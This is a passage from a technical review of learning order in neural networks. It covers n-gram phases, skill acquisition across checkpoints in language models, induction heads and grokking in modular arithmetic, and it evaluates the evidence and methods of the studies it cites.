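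They then trained networks with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and sampled artificial texts from them with interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33, respectively. Text from the two-layer network contains phrases like "hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They also trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the real stories to fill in hidden words, and tested it on the artificial texts. Its losses on the different texts coincided until about step 6,000. By step 30,000 the loss had stopped falling on the order-3 and order-9 texts, but it kept falling on the order-33 text until training ended at about step 100,000. A small next-word model showed the same pattern, and its low-order losses were flat after 500 steps.

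The result supports the idea that networks learn lower-order interactions before higher-order ones, with a caveat similar to the one about the more realistic images. The order-33 text is the closest of the three to real stories, so any model that keeps improving on real stories should keep improving on that text too. The orders are also upper limits, so the deeper network's advantage may come partly from fitting low-order interactions better. Rende and colleagues also note that their sampling method may leave traces of the original stories in the artificial ones.

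### The same phases across architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models with n-grams up to n = 5. They used 1,418 model instances, counting each saved checkpoint separately, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These include the Pythia models and transformers of the GPT-2 design. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 models of their own, which supply 1,314 of the checkpoints. Six are transformers, six are Mamba models (a state-space design), and six are RWKV models (a modern recurrent network that reads text one token at a time).

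Michaelov and colleagues collected about 158,000 words in sentences that appeared in none of the training data and recorded the probability that each model gave to most of these words. They then correlated each word's log-probability with its n-gram log-probability in the model's own training data. The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to n = 5. After each peak the correlation fell, and it fell further in larger models. Chang, Tu and Bergen had reported such a sequence for one size of transformer in 2024, and Michaelov and colleagues found it in all three architectures they tested. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of any two of their 18 models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93.

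In a second analysis, Michaelov and colleagues tested how well they could predict the models' behavior from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They measured similarity with ready-made word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. At the point in training when frequency mattered most, the three quantities together explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model.

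The fit peaked at 98 percent early in training, then dropped sharply as the weight on frequency fell and the weight on 5-grams rose. The drop was largest in the largest models, though the fit never fell below 50 percent. Late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified. In the same period, the largest models began to outscore the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, and Michaelov and colleagues infer that the largest models were by then using cues more complex than these three.

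### Why correlation is not computation

A correlation between a model's predictions and bigram probabilities doesn't show that the model computes those probabilities. Bigram counts estimate what comes next, so any good predictor will agree with them much of the time. For example, bigram counts make "Kong" almost certain after "Hong". A model that stores a table of word pairs would make the same prediction, but so would one that recognizes the city's name from the whole sentence.

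Differences in word frequency can also produce a high share of explained variance. One word may make up a twentieth of all text and another a millionth, a gap of almost 11 in natural logarithms. A model that has learned roughly how common each word is therefore accounts for much of the variance, even if it makes poor use of context. This is probably why the fit is best when the models are still poor.

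The random-text experiments come closer to a test, because they remove everything except the n-gram statistics and check that the model still predicts well. Another approach is to look inside the model. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025), cited by Michaelov and colleagues, identified parts of the Pythia models that carry out bigram prediction. These parts persisted through training, although they seemed to become less effective and less distinct in later stages. This is evidence that transformers do compute bigram predictions. Nobody has shown the same for the Mamba and RWKV models, whose correlations look similar, and Michaelov and colleagues leave the question open.

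They also cite a 2024 study by Nguyen that used rules built from n-grams in the training data. For each word, Nguyen chose the rule that best matched the model. These rules gave the same top prediction as the model in up to 68 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the data and the procedure. Choosing a rule separately for each word makes agreement easier to reach, and agreement does not show that the model used that rule.

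### Predicting when a model learns a fact

If token statistics set the order of learning, counts made before training should predict when a model learns a fact. Picozzi (2026) tested this in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, using facts that each pair a right answer with an alternative, such as "Rome" and "Paris" for the prompt "The capital of Italy is". The *n-gram margin* measures how strongly the counts favor the right answer. The unigram margin depends only on how common each word is, while the bigram and trigram margins depend on the preceding words. The model counts as having acquired a fact at the first training step after which its preference for the right answer stays above a fixed threshold.

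Picozzi fitted a predictor for each of three Pythia sizes on an initial set of facts, then applied it unchanged to new facts, 180 for the models with 70 and 160 million parameters and 300 for the model with 410 million. The margins explained 78 to 79 percent of the variance in how the models' preferences developed. The median error in predicted acquisition time was a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 (0.77 to 0.96 in log2 units). The predictor did better than two baselines, one that predicted the same time for every fact and one that used randomly shuffled labels.

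A factor of almost two is imprecise, but acquisition times can span several powers of ten, so the counts are still informative. However, neither baseline uses word counts, so beating them doesn't show how much the pairs and triples add to word frequency. The predictor is also fitted separately to each model size, so predicting acquisition times for a new size would first require learning curves from a model of that size. All three models are small, and the largest has about a thirtieth as many parameters as the largest Pythia model. The fit describes only a preference between two answers, which is easier than producing the right one.

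### Frequency and order in text

Biderman and colleagues' doubt about common patterns is most serious for n-grams, because every token a model reads is evidence about single-word frequencies, while any particular long sequence appears rarely. The table assumes that a learner needs 100 occurrences to estimate a frequency to within about 10 percent. Its rates are illustrative, and each step covers about 2 million tokens, as in Pythia's training.

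| Pattern | How often it occurs | Tokens needed for 100 occurrences | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly common word | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 0.5 |
| A particular pair | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 500 |
| A particular triple | 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 |

Scarcity of this kind explains late learning better than early learning. A program that counted words would know the frequencies of common ones after one step, but the Pythia models took dozens of steps to match unigram text, so gradient descent, rather than a shortage of examples, limited their speed at that stage. Exposure alone doesn't set the timing of the phases either. Michaelov and colleagues found that models reading about half a million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which read four times as much per step. They therefore needed less than a quarter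 of the text, though other differences between the training runs may account for this.

Comparing common word pairs with rare single words would separate the two explanations. The pair "of the" is more common than nearly every single word, so if frequency alone set the order, models should learn to predict "the" after "of" before they learn how common a rare word is. These studies average over all words or all pairs, so their results don't distinguish between the explanations.

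The frequency explanation is much weaker for images. Every photograph contributes to its class's means, covariances and fourth-order cumulants, so none of these is rarer than the others in the training data. The order that Refinetti and colleagues and Belrose and colleagues observed must come from something else, most likely the size of each statistic's effect on the loss.

Picozzi's randomized experiments hold frequency fixed in text-like data. He invented languages in which the evidence for a fact can sit at different depths, with no statistic below the assigned depth favoring the right answer, and randomly assigned otherwise identical facts to depths. In the first experiment, the facts that a model learned soonest took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn when their evidence was at the deepest level as when it was at the shallowest. A second experiment used three transformer designs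 and two languages, and showed the model each fact equally often. Deeper evidence delayed learning by a factor of 1.75 to 2.86 in all six combinations, while control comparisons showed no delay.

The strict frequency explanation predicts no delay here, so it fails for these languages. They are extreme cases, since lower-order statistics give no information about the answer, and one of the two languages is built on the parity of four cues. The leap theory also predicts slow learning in such cases. In natural text, shorter runs usually give part of the answer, and deeper evidence is usually also rarer. Picozzi's results therefore don't show how much of the n-gram sequence in Pythia comes from order and how much from frequency.

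## The order in which language models acquire skills

Word counts can predict roughly when a small language model will start to assign a higher probability to "Rome" than to "Paris" as the capital of Italy. They are less useful for abilities such as subject-verb agreement or two-step arithmetic, because no fixed sequence of words corresponds to these abilities. The evidence for when models acquire them comes from testing checkpoints saved during training.

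### Grammar before facts

In an early study, *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of RoBERTa, a *masked language model*, which learns by filling in words hidden from a text. They trained it on 46 billion tokens, saved about 62 checkpoints and ran five sets of tests on each. One set, BLiMP, consists of pairs of English sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The model passes if it gives "These casseroles disgust Kayla" a higher probability than "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". In the tests of facts, the model had to supply a missing word, such as Humphrey Cobb's occupation besides novelist (screenwriter).

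On the two sets of grammar tests, the model reached 97 percent of its best score after 20 and 36 percent of the training, respectively. On most tests of facts and common sense, it needed more than half of the training to reach that level. It hardly learned many of the reasoning tests, and it did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of objects.

The order stayed the same when Liu, Wang and colleagues trained on encyclopedia articles, news or stories alone, and when they varied the amount of text from 4 to 36 gigabytes. Learning speed changed, most of all for facts, which the model learned very slowly from stories. Stories probably state few of the tested facts, so this result fits the idea that frequency affects when a model learns something.

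Measuring progress against the model's own best score can give absurd results. In one reasoning test, the model had to choose a word such as "never" or "always" to say how often chickens have horns. The model scored highest before any training, so by the 97 percent rule it had already acquired the skill.

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, asked whether different models learn grammar in the same order. They described each checkpoint by its accuracy on each of the 67 BLiMP tests, which have 1,000 sentence pairs each. Two checkpoints are similar if these accuracies correlate, meaning that the same tests are easy for both. Because models of different sizes learn at different speeds, the researchers compared models at points where the models predicted ordinary text equally well.

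The accuracies of two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, had a correlation above 0.9 across tests throughout training. Four copies of the smaller model with different random initializations also had similar accuracies. Changing the training text affected the results more than changing the initialization, but this effect shrank during training. A five-token n-gram model with the same average accuracy did well on different tests, so the tests alone don't determine the order.

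Choshen and colleagues also compared the learning order with sentence length and syntactic depth (the longest path from any word to the top of the sentence's grammatical tree), two measures of complexity that need no training. Neither predicted well which tests were hard for the models. Such comparisons with an independent measure are rare for language skills. These may have been the wrong measures, though, because they describe whole sentences and not the point of grammar being tested. "This car had talked to Bell" is short and shallow, but to reject it a model must have learned that cars don't talk.

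A model can also pass a test without learning the rule the test is named after. A model that uses only word frequencies got a perfect score on seven of the 67 tests and zero on eight. To pass one test of pronouns, a model only needs to prefer "he" or "she" to words like "himself". The neural models did well on some such tests early in training and worse later, when they relied more on context, so their early success is weak evidence that they had learned the rule.

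### Sudden gains

Some skills appear abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, another masked language model, from three random starts. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations, for example by linking an adjective to its noun. The score on BLiMP jumped soon afterwards.

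To date such jumps, Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest upward bend in a curve f, the time t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where Δ is a fixed interval. If accuracy at successive checkpoints is 50, 51, 53, 70 and 80 percent, the bend is at 53. A rule that waits for 75 percent would date the same skill two checkpoints later. The two methods can even rank skills differently, because one marks when improvement begins and the other when it has gone far enough.

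An internal structure that appears just before a skill may have nothing to do with it. Chen and colleagues therefore penalized attention between grammatically linked words. When they kept the penalty on throughout training, the specialized heads didn't form and grammar scores didn't jump. This is better evidence than order alone that the jump depends on the heads.

Models trained with a penalty on grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps were better at step 100,000 than models trained without it, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that grammatical attention is a simple strategy that competes with another useful one. When the penalty was permanent, the loss curve had a separate early bend at around 6,000 steps, which they interpret as the onset of that other strategy.

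They also tracked the model's complexity using several measures, including the *intrinsic dimension* of its internal representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. By these measures, complexity fell for most of training and rose only between the onset of grammatical attention and the jump in grammar scores.

The best-known sudden gain is the *induction head*, a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern. If "Mr Dursley" appears in a text and "Mr" comes up again, the induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it, and the second uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training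 and found that those with more than one layer formed induction heads in a short period early on. The training loss has a visible bump during this period.

The models became much better at using earlier text in the same period that induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. When they changed the models' design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced the improvement. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the two changes coincide, which leaves more room for other explanations.

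An induction head follows the short rule "copy whatever followed this token last time", which works for any tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a minimal version of this task with a modified transformer. The time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length, the number of tokens the model can look back over, even though the rule stayed the same. Similarly, in the solvable models, adding irrelevant bits to parity lengthened training far more than it lengthened the description.

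*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found a sudden drop in loss as induction heads formed in a small controlled task. Before the drop, first-layer heads helped reduce the loss, but by the end of training the model no longer needed their direct contribution. A model can therefore learn a strategy early in training and later stop relying on it.

### The Implicit Curriculum study

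Each of these studies covered one kind of skill or one family of models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* to test what they call the *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*. It holds that models acquire skills in a stable order that is similar across models, and that simple skills come before the skills built from them.

Liu, Sun and colleagues wrote 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. Simple tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and doing a short sum. Composite tasks chain simple ones together. Examples are turning "run" into "RUNNING", and translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards as "olleh". Because the researchers built the chains themselves, they knew the parts of each one in advance. They point out that this doesn't show how a model solves the task.

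All the models were open, with public checkpoints and between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They came from the Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families and the LLM360 project, whose two models were trained on very different mixtures of code and ordinary text. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training. They defined a task's acquisition time as the first checkpoint at which the model got at least 80 percent of answers exactly right.

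The rank correlation between the orders in which two models acquired skills averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The paper's text lists nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but its correlation table has ten, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The lowest correlation was between the largest OLMo 2 model and the smallest Pythia model. The models first learned copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to, then changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks.

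Liu, Sun and colleagues rank all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last, which raises these correlations. Suppose that two models learn the same five tasks out of ten, in unrelated orders, and never learn the other five. Their rank correlation will average 0.86, because the same five tasks tie for last in both rankings. A high correlation can therefore come partly from the models failing at the same tasks, rather than from learning the others in a similar order.

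### Parts and wholes

Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than either of their parts, which was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one part, and in three it came before both. The count must include some tasks more than once, because 76 is twice the number of composite tasks.

The 54 regular cases are weaker evidence than they look. If a model gets each of two steps right independently, it needs about 89 percent accuracy on each step to get 80 percent of the chains right (0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8). The chain will then cross the 80 percent line after both parts, even if learning the parts did nothing to help the model learn the chain. With only about 20 checkpoints, a part and a whole can also cross the line between the same two checkpoints, and the whole then counts as learned "no earlier" than the part.

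A better test of whether a composite skill depends on a component skill would resemble the one Chen and colleagues ran on BERT. Researchers would delay the component skill, for instance by removing texts that exercise it, and see whether the composite skill was delayed too.

The exceptions may also come from the tests. All three cases in which a composite beat both of its parts involve finding a first letter. In the simple version, the model has to find the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while in the composite versions it works on a single word, such as "afghanistan". If single words are easier, the composite task isn't harder than the simple one. So even a dependency that researchers design themselves holds only if the tests of the parts match what the composite requires.

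### Predicting the learning curve of a held-out task

Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity on a task predicts when the model learns it. They gave the model several examples of a task in the prompt and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They then averaged this activity over the prompts that the model answered correctly to get a *function vector*, a list of numbers that represents the task.

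They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks in nine models from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors. If a task's vector lies midway between those of two other tasks, its predicted curve is roughly the average of theirs.

The squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the squared correlation was 0.99 for translating French into English and writing the result in capitals, but only 0.51 for the same task from English into French.

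Making the predictions from simple tasks alone raised the average error by about 13 points, so the curves of composite tasks have something in common that the curves of their parts don't capture. The squared correlation fell much less, and rose slightly for the largest model, because it measures whether two curves have the same shape and is unaffected by a constant gap between them.

The results show that tasks a model handles in similar ways have similar learning curves. These predictions can't be used to work out, before training, when a model will acquire a skill, because a function vector for a task requires prompts that the model answers correctly. The model must therefore already have learned the task to some extent.

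### Fixed and relative thresholds

The shared order depends on how researchers define acquisition. Suppose that a large and a small model take three tests at five checkpoints, and that each test is scored by the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | 20 billion tokens | 40 billion | 60 billion | 80 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, copying | 60 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
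| Large, plurals | 20 | 50 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Large, two-step sums | 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Small, copying | 30 | 60 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Small, plurals | 10 | 30 | 50 | 82 | 90 |
| Small, two-step sums | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a fixed threshold of 80 percent, the large model acquires copying, then plurals, then sums. The small model acquires copying, then plurals, and never acquires sums, so the rank correlation between the two orders is 1. If the threshold is instead 80 percent of each model's own best score on each task, the large model's order doesn't change. But the small model's best score on sums is 10 percent, so it needs only 8 percent, which it reaches at the first checkpoint. Sums therefore come first in its order, and the rank correlation falls to −0.5.

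The real data show the same effect. In an appendix, Liu, Sun and colleagues compared four definitions of acquisition over 36 pairs of models:

| Definition of acquisition | Mean correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 percent correct | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| At least 80 percent correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| At least 50 percent of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
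| At least 80 percent of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They explain the difference by noting that a weak model can reach a fraction of a low best score without being able to do the task. They argue that a fixed threshold marks when a computation starts to work. Under a fixed threshold, the tasks that models fail at tie for last place, which probably accounts for some of the difference too. Under a relative threshold, every task with a best score above zero gets an acquisition time, so the models can no longer agree simply by failing at the same tasks.

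Fixed thresholds also have problems. Some of the logic tests have only 12 yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses will get at least ten right about 2 percent of the time, and over 20 independent checkpoints it has about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once. Requiring a model to pass at three checkpoints in a row deals with this, and the correlation stays high. But any threshold ignores gradual improvement below it. Comparing models this way also assumes that a skill the small model acquires late is the same skill in the large one, which the test can't establish.

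In my invented example and in the appendix, the order in which models acquire skills holds up much better as a claim about when tasks become feasible than as a claim about when a model makes most of its progress on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues ranked grammar before facts based on when models made most of their progress.

### Ordering skills by how much they reduce the loss

Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the order in 2023, the *quanta hypothesis*. As Liu, Sun and colleagues summarize it, a model learns many separate skills, or quanta, in order of how much each one reduces the loss. On this account, a model learns a skill early if the skill is needed often in text and makes the next token much easier to predict.

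The hypothesis was meant to explain why the loss falls smoothly as models and data sets grow, even though individual skills arrive suddenly. If the kth skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k², the reduction still available after learning n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n. After 10 skills, it is about 0.095 times the reduction from the first skill, and after 100 skills, about 0.010 times. Each skill can be learned in one jump, but once a model has learned a few dozen, the jumps are too small to see in the total loss.

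Ordering skills by usefulness can give a different result from ordering them by complexity or by composition. The figures below are invented, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Skill | Shortest description | How often text calls for it | Bits saved each time | Saving, in millionths of a bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a word in capitals | Short rule | 1 token in 10,000 | 2 | 200 |
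| Translating common French words | Long word list | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Translating and writing in capitals | Long word list and short rule | 1 in 10 million | 5 | 0.5 |
| Spelling a word backwards | Short rule | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.1 |

The quanta hypothesis predicts the order of the rows. If models learned skills in order of description length, spelling backwards would come near the start and translation near the end. A compositional order requires only that the third skill come after the first two, so spelling backwards could come at any time.

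All three accounts predict that models learn the combined skill after its parts, so finding that order doesn't help us choose between them. The Implicit Curriculum study's results on spelling words backwards do help. Chains that included this skill usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training, while models learned several chains that included translation. This is evidence against the description-length account, at least when we measure description length on letters, because reversing letters is a short rule. But a language model that receives "Afghanistan" as one or a few tokens has to learn how each token is spelled before it can reverse the word, so the rule isn't short for that model.

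The quanta hypothesis is close to the view that models learn common patterns first, except that the order also depends on how much each use of a skill reduces the loss. It treats the contributions of skills as independent, which fits badly with induction heads, since one of the two heads contributes little to induction without the other. It also risks circularity. Liu, Sun and colleagues note that researchers have to find the quanta after training, and that these often don't correspond to skills people would recognize.

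There is some evidence that smooth loss curves can hide jumps in particular skills. Biderman and colleagues report that Kangaslahti and colleagues found such jumps, which became visible only when they split the loss by type of example. Tracking a model's internal features is another way to look for changes that the total loss hides. Liu, Sun and colleagues cite Ge and colleagues (2025), who did this across checkpoints with sparse dictionary learning, a method that breaks internal activity into many parts, few of them active at a time.

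### Earlier training changes acquisition times

If the time at which a model learns a skill depended only on the skill and the text, the model's earlier training wouldn't affect it. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter transformer on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before it saw any ordinary language. Each example required the model to produce the next step of a derivation, such as concluding "Q or P" from "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". They then replaced the parts of the network tied to the logical symbols and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

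On 17 tasks from the Implicit Curriculum study, a model trained first on logic reached an average accuracy of 80 percent after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training. It finished at 87.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the other model. Training first on sorting and other set operations gave 76.8 percent, and training first on bracket-matching languages gave 80.3 percent, so symbolic training in general doesn't explain the gain.

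All four models scored similarly on BLiMP, reaching about 80 percent within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then leveling off. Training on logic helped most with word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, so it did not speed up the learning of all skills equally. That could change the order in which models learn them, but we can't tell from average accuracies whether it did. The choice of tasks also favors the method somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one of the models with symbolic training reached 80 percent.

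Two models with the same design, trained on the same text, can acquire the same skills at very different times. Acquisition time therefore depends on the model and its training history as well as on the skill.

### No complexity score for skills, and few models to study

Researchers still lack a good way to measure the complexity of a skill in advance. Liu, Sun and colleagues say that notions of simplicity are often underspecified, and that measures designed for functions can't be used for tasks. Because their own tasks have a known composition, a chain of tasks can be ranked as more complex than its parts, but this doesn't show whether forming plurals is simpler than recalling capital cities.

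A school curriculum comes closer to an independent ranking. Liu, Sun and colleagues cite Mishra and colleagues (2025), who found that language models acquire mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the human curriculum, even when trained on data in random order. But curricula partly reflect what pupils find hard, and elementary mathematics may also be more common in the training text. Picozzi varied the complexity of facts in invented languages while holding their frequency equal, but none of these studies did the same for skills.

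This research is also limited in the models it can cover, because it needs checkpoints from throughout training and so relies on developers who release them. The largest models in the Implicit Curriculum study have 13 billion parameters, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) uses Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. None of this work covers the strongest current models, and without public checkpoints, outside researchers can't check whether those models acquire skills in the same order.

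The spacing of checkpoints also matters. The October study uses eleven Pythia checkpoints from the first 512 steps, but its first checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model is at step 1,000. The Pythia models had already passed through the low points for single words and word pairs by that step, so OLMo 2 could have learned a skill that depends on those early statistics before its first measurement.

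## When the simpler solution is learned last

Modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, can clearly test the idea that networks learn functions with shorter descriptions first, because we can compare the length of its rule with the length of a list of memorized answers. Small networks often learn the list first and the shorter rule much later. The order in which language models acquire skills can't clearly contradict the idea, because nobody can measure the length of the shortest program for a skill such as forming plurals.

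### Grokking in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic, the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock hours use modulus 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. With modulus 113, 100 + 50 = 37.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for such an operation and tested them on the rest. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 38 comes after 37. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly changed until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to approach 100 percent.

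The delay depends on the amount of training data. On a task with permutations, when the networks trained on about 25 to 30 percent of the table, each 1 percent reduction in the training data increased the number of steps they needed to generalize by 40 to 50 percent, while the time to fit the training questions fell slightly. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and test questions rose more or less together.

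Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out which rule the network ends up with. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalized after about 10,000 epochs. By then, the network was turning each number into an angle, as a clock does, and adding the angles. For inputs a and b, the score of a possible answer c was approximately a weighted sum of the terms

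cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single value of k wouldn't separate the answers well. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. With k = 14 alone, 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. With all five terms weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relies on these terms. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent.

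Other networks compute the same function with circuits of different sizes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that one-layer transformers use three to eight frequencies, while the number used by one-layer networks without attention is about half the modulus (which would be 56 here). A function's complexity is therefore different from the complexity of the circuit that computes it.

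### The list and the rule in bits

The training set contains 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,800. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to record, so a list of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits. The rule can be written in code as (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits.

This comparison is slightly too favorable to the rule, because the order of the numbers is built into the programming language but not into the network. Adding the roughly 600 bits needed to specify the order of 113 symbols brings the rule to just under 700 bits.

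The list has a shorter description than it seems, because its answers follow the rule. A program could imitate the memorizing network by applying the rule to the training pairs and giving wrong answers to the others. But the program would also have to specify which pairs were in the training set, and specifying a random 30 percent of the table takes about 11,000 bits. The memorizing function is therefore at least 16 times as complex as the rule by description length, yet the network learns the memorizing function first.

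### The rule forms before it shows

Test accuracy improves only well after the network starts to learn the rule, so Nanda and colleagues also tracked the five frequencies throughout training. They measured the test loss using only those frequencies, and the training loss with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, while its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The test loss fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network removed what remained of the memorized answers.

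The network therefore starts learning the rule thousands of epochs before accuracy jumps, much as SGD makes hidden progress on parity. But memorization still came first by the more sensitive measure.

### Why training ends with the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, to explain why a network keeps changing after it reaches perfect training accuracy. A circuit is *efficient* if it gives the right answer a high score using weights with a small norm.

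Suppose that a memorizing circuit and a general circuit both give the right answer a score of 10 and all other answers 0. Both then have a cross-entropy loss of 0.005. If the memorizing circuit needs weights of norm 40 and the general one needs 30, a penalty of 0.00005 times the squared norm adds 0.080 to the loss of the memorizing circuit and 0.045 to that of the general one. The totals are 0.085 and 0.050, so gradient descent can still lower the total by moving weight from the memorizing circuit to the general one.

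A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, but a general circuit does not, because it already handles the new examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed both claims, using networks trained on random labels to study memorization and networks trained on plenty of data to study the general rule.

The theory implies that below some critical amount of data, memorization is the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it, which they call *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the whole table until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a sharp threshold, test accuracy fell almost to zero, and the threshold didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also looked near the critical size for networks that generalize late and only partly, and found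 at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs. These results are strong because the theory predicted the first behavior and suggested the second before anyone had reported either.

Efficiency and description length are different measures. By the count in bits above, the list becomes longer than the rule at about 100 answers, while Varma and colleagues estimate that the critical size is somewhat below 1,500. Between these two sizes, the rule has the shorter description but memorization needs smaller weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that networks remove the memorized solution because it is more complex and because weight decay disfavors it. In this range, the memorized solution would be more complex by description length, but weight decay would favor it.

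The theory also assumes the learning order instead of explaining it. In a simplified model, Varma and colleagues got the delay only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When the two circuits were learned equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss. They list why the general circuit is slower to learn as an open question. Perhaps storing a single answer lowers the loss immediately, whereas an angle is useful only once many parts of the network use it consistently.

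### Large starting weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the size of the weights. In their experiments, solutions that generalize had norms close to some value w_c, while solutions that only fit the training set were plentiful at larger norms. A network that starts with a larger norm w₀ soon finds a memorizing solution nearby. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the weights by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the network reaches w_c after a time of about

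ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If the weights start out twice as large as they should be, this is 0.7 units of time for γ = 1 and 23 units for γ = 0.03. In a small test network, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts, while the time to fit the training set didn't depend on γ.

They used this account to produce grokking on ordinary data. A network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits instead of 60,000, with enlarged starting weights, fitted those digits quickly and generalized much later. They also produced grokking on the properties of molecules and found weaker delays on film reviews. When they held the norm of a transformer's weights at 0.8 times its usual starting value while it learned addition modulo 113, training and test accuracy rose together. The same network can therefore learn the list long before the rule or show almost no delay, depending on a setting unrelated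 to the complexity of either function.

### Complexity that rises and then falls

If description length always rose during training, it would not fall when a network groks. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) estimated the description length of the network itself by compressing its weights. Most of the information in the weights is random noise left over from the start of training, which hides any change. They therefore rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with a standard program.

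The compressed size of networks trained with weight decay or a stronger penalty rose while they memorized, then fell as they generalized. This happened for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Networks trained without a penalty stayed complex and never generalized.

The stronger penalty weakens the evidence somewhat, because it pushes networks toward matrices of low effective rank, which the compression method then exploits. The networks with weight decay alone are a fairer test, but when DeMoss and colleagues compressed them only by rounding the weights, they couldn't detect the rise and fall for addition and subtraction. The measure also gives only an upper limit on complexity. Still, the results agree with the calculation in bits, which needs no trained network.

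### Strategies that appear and fade

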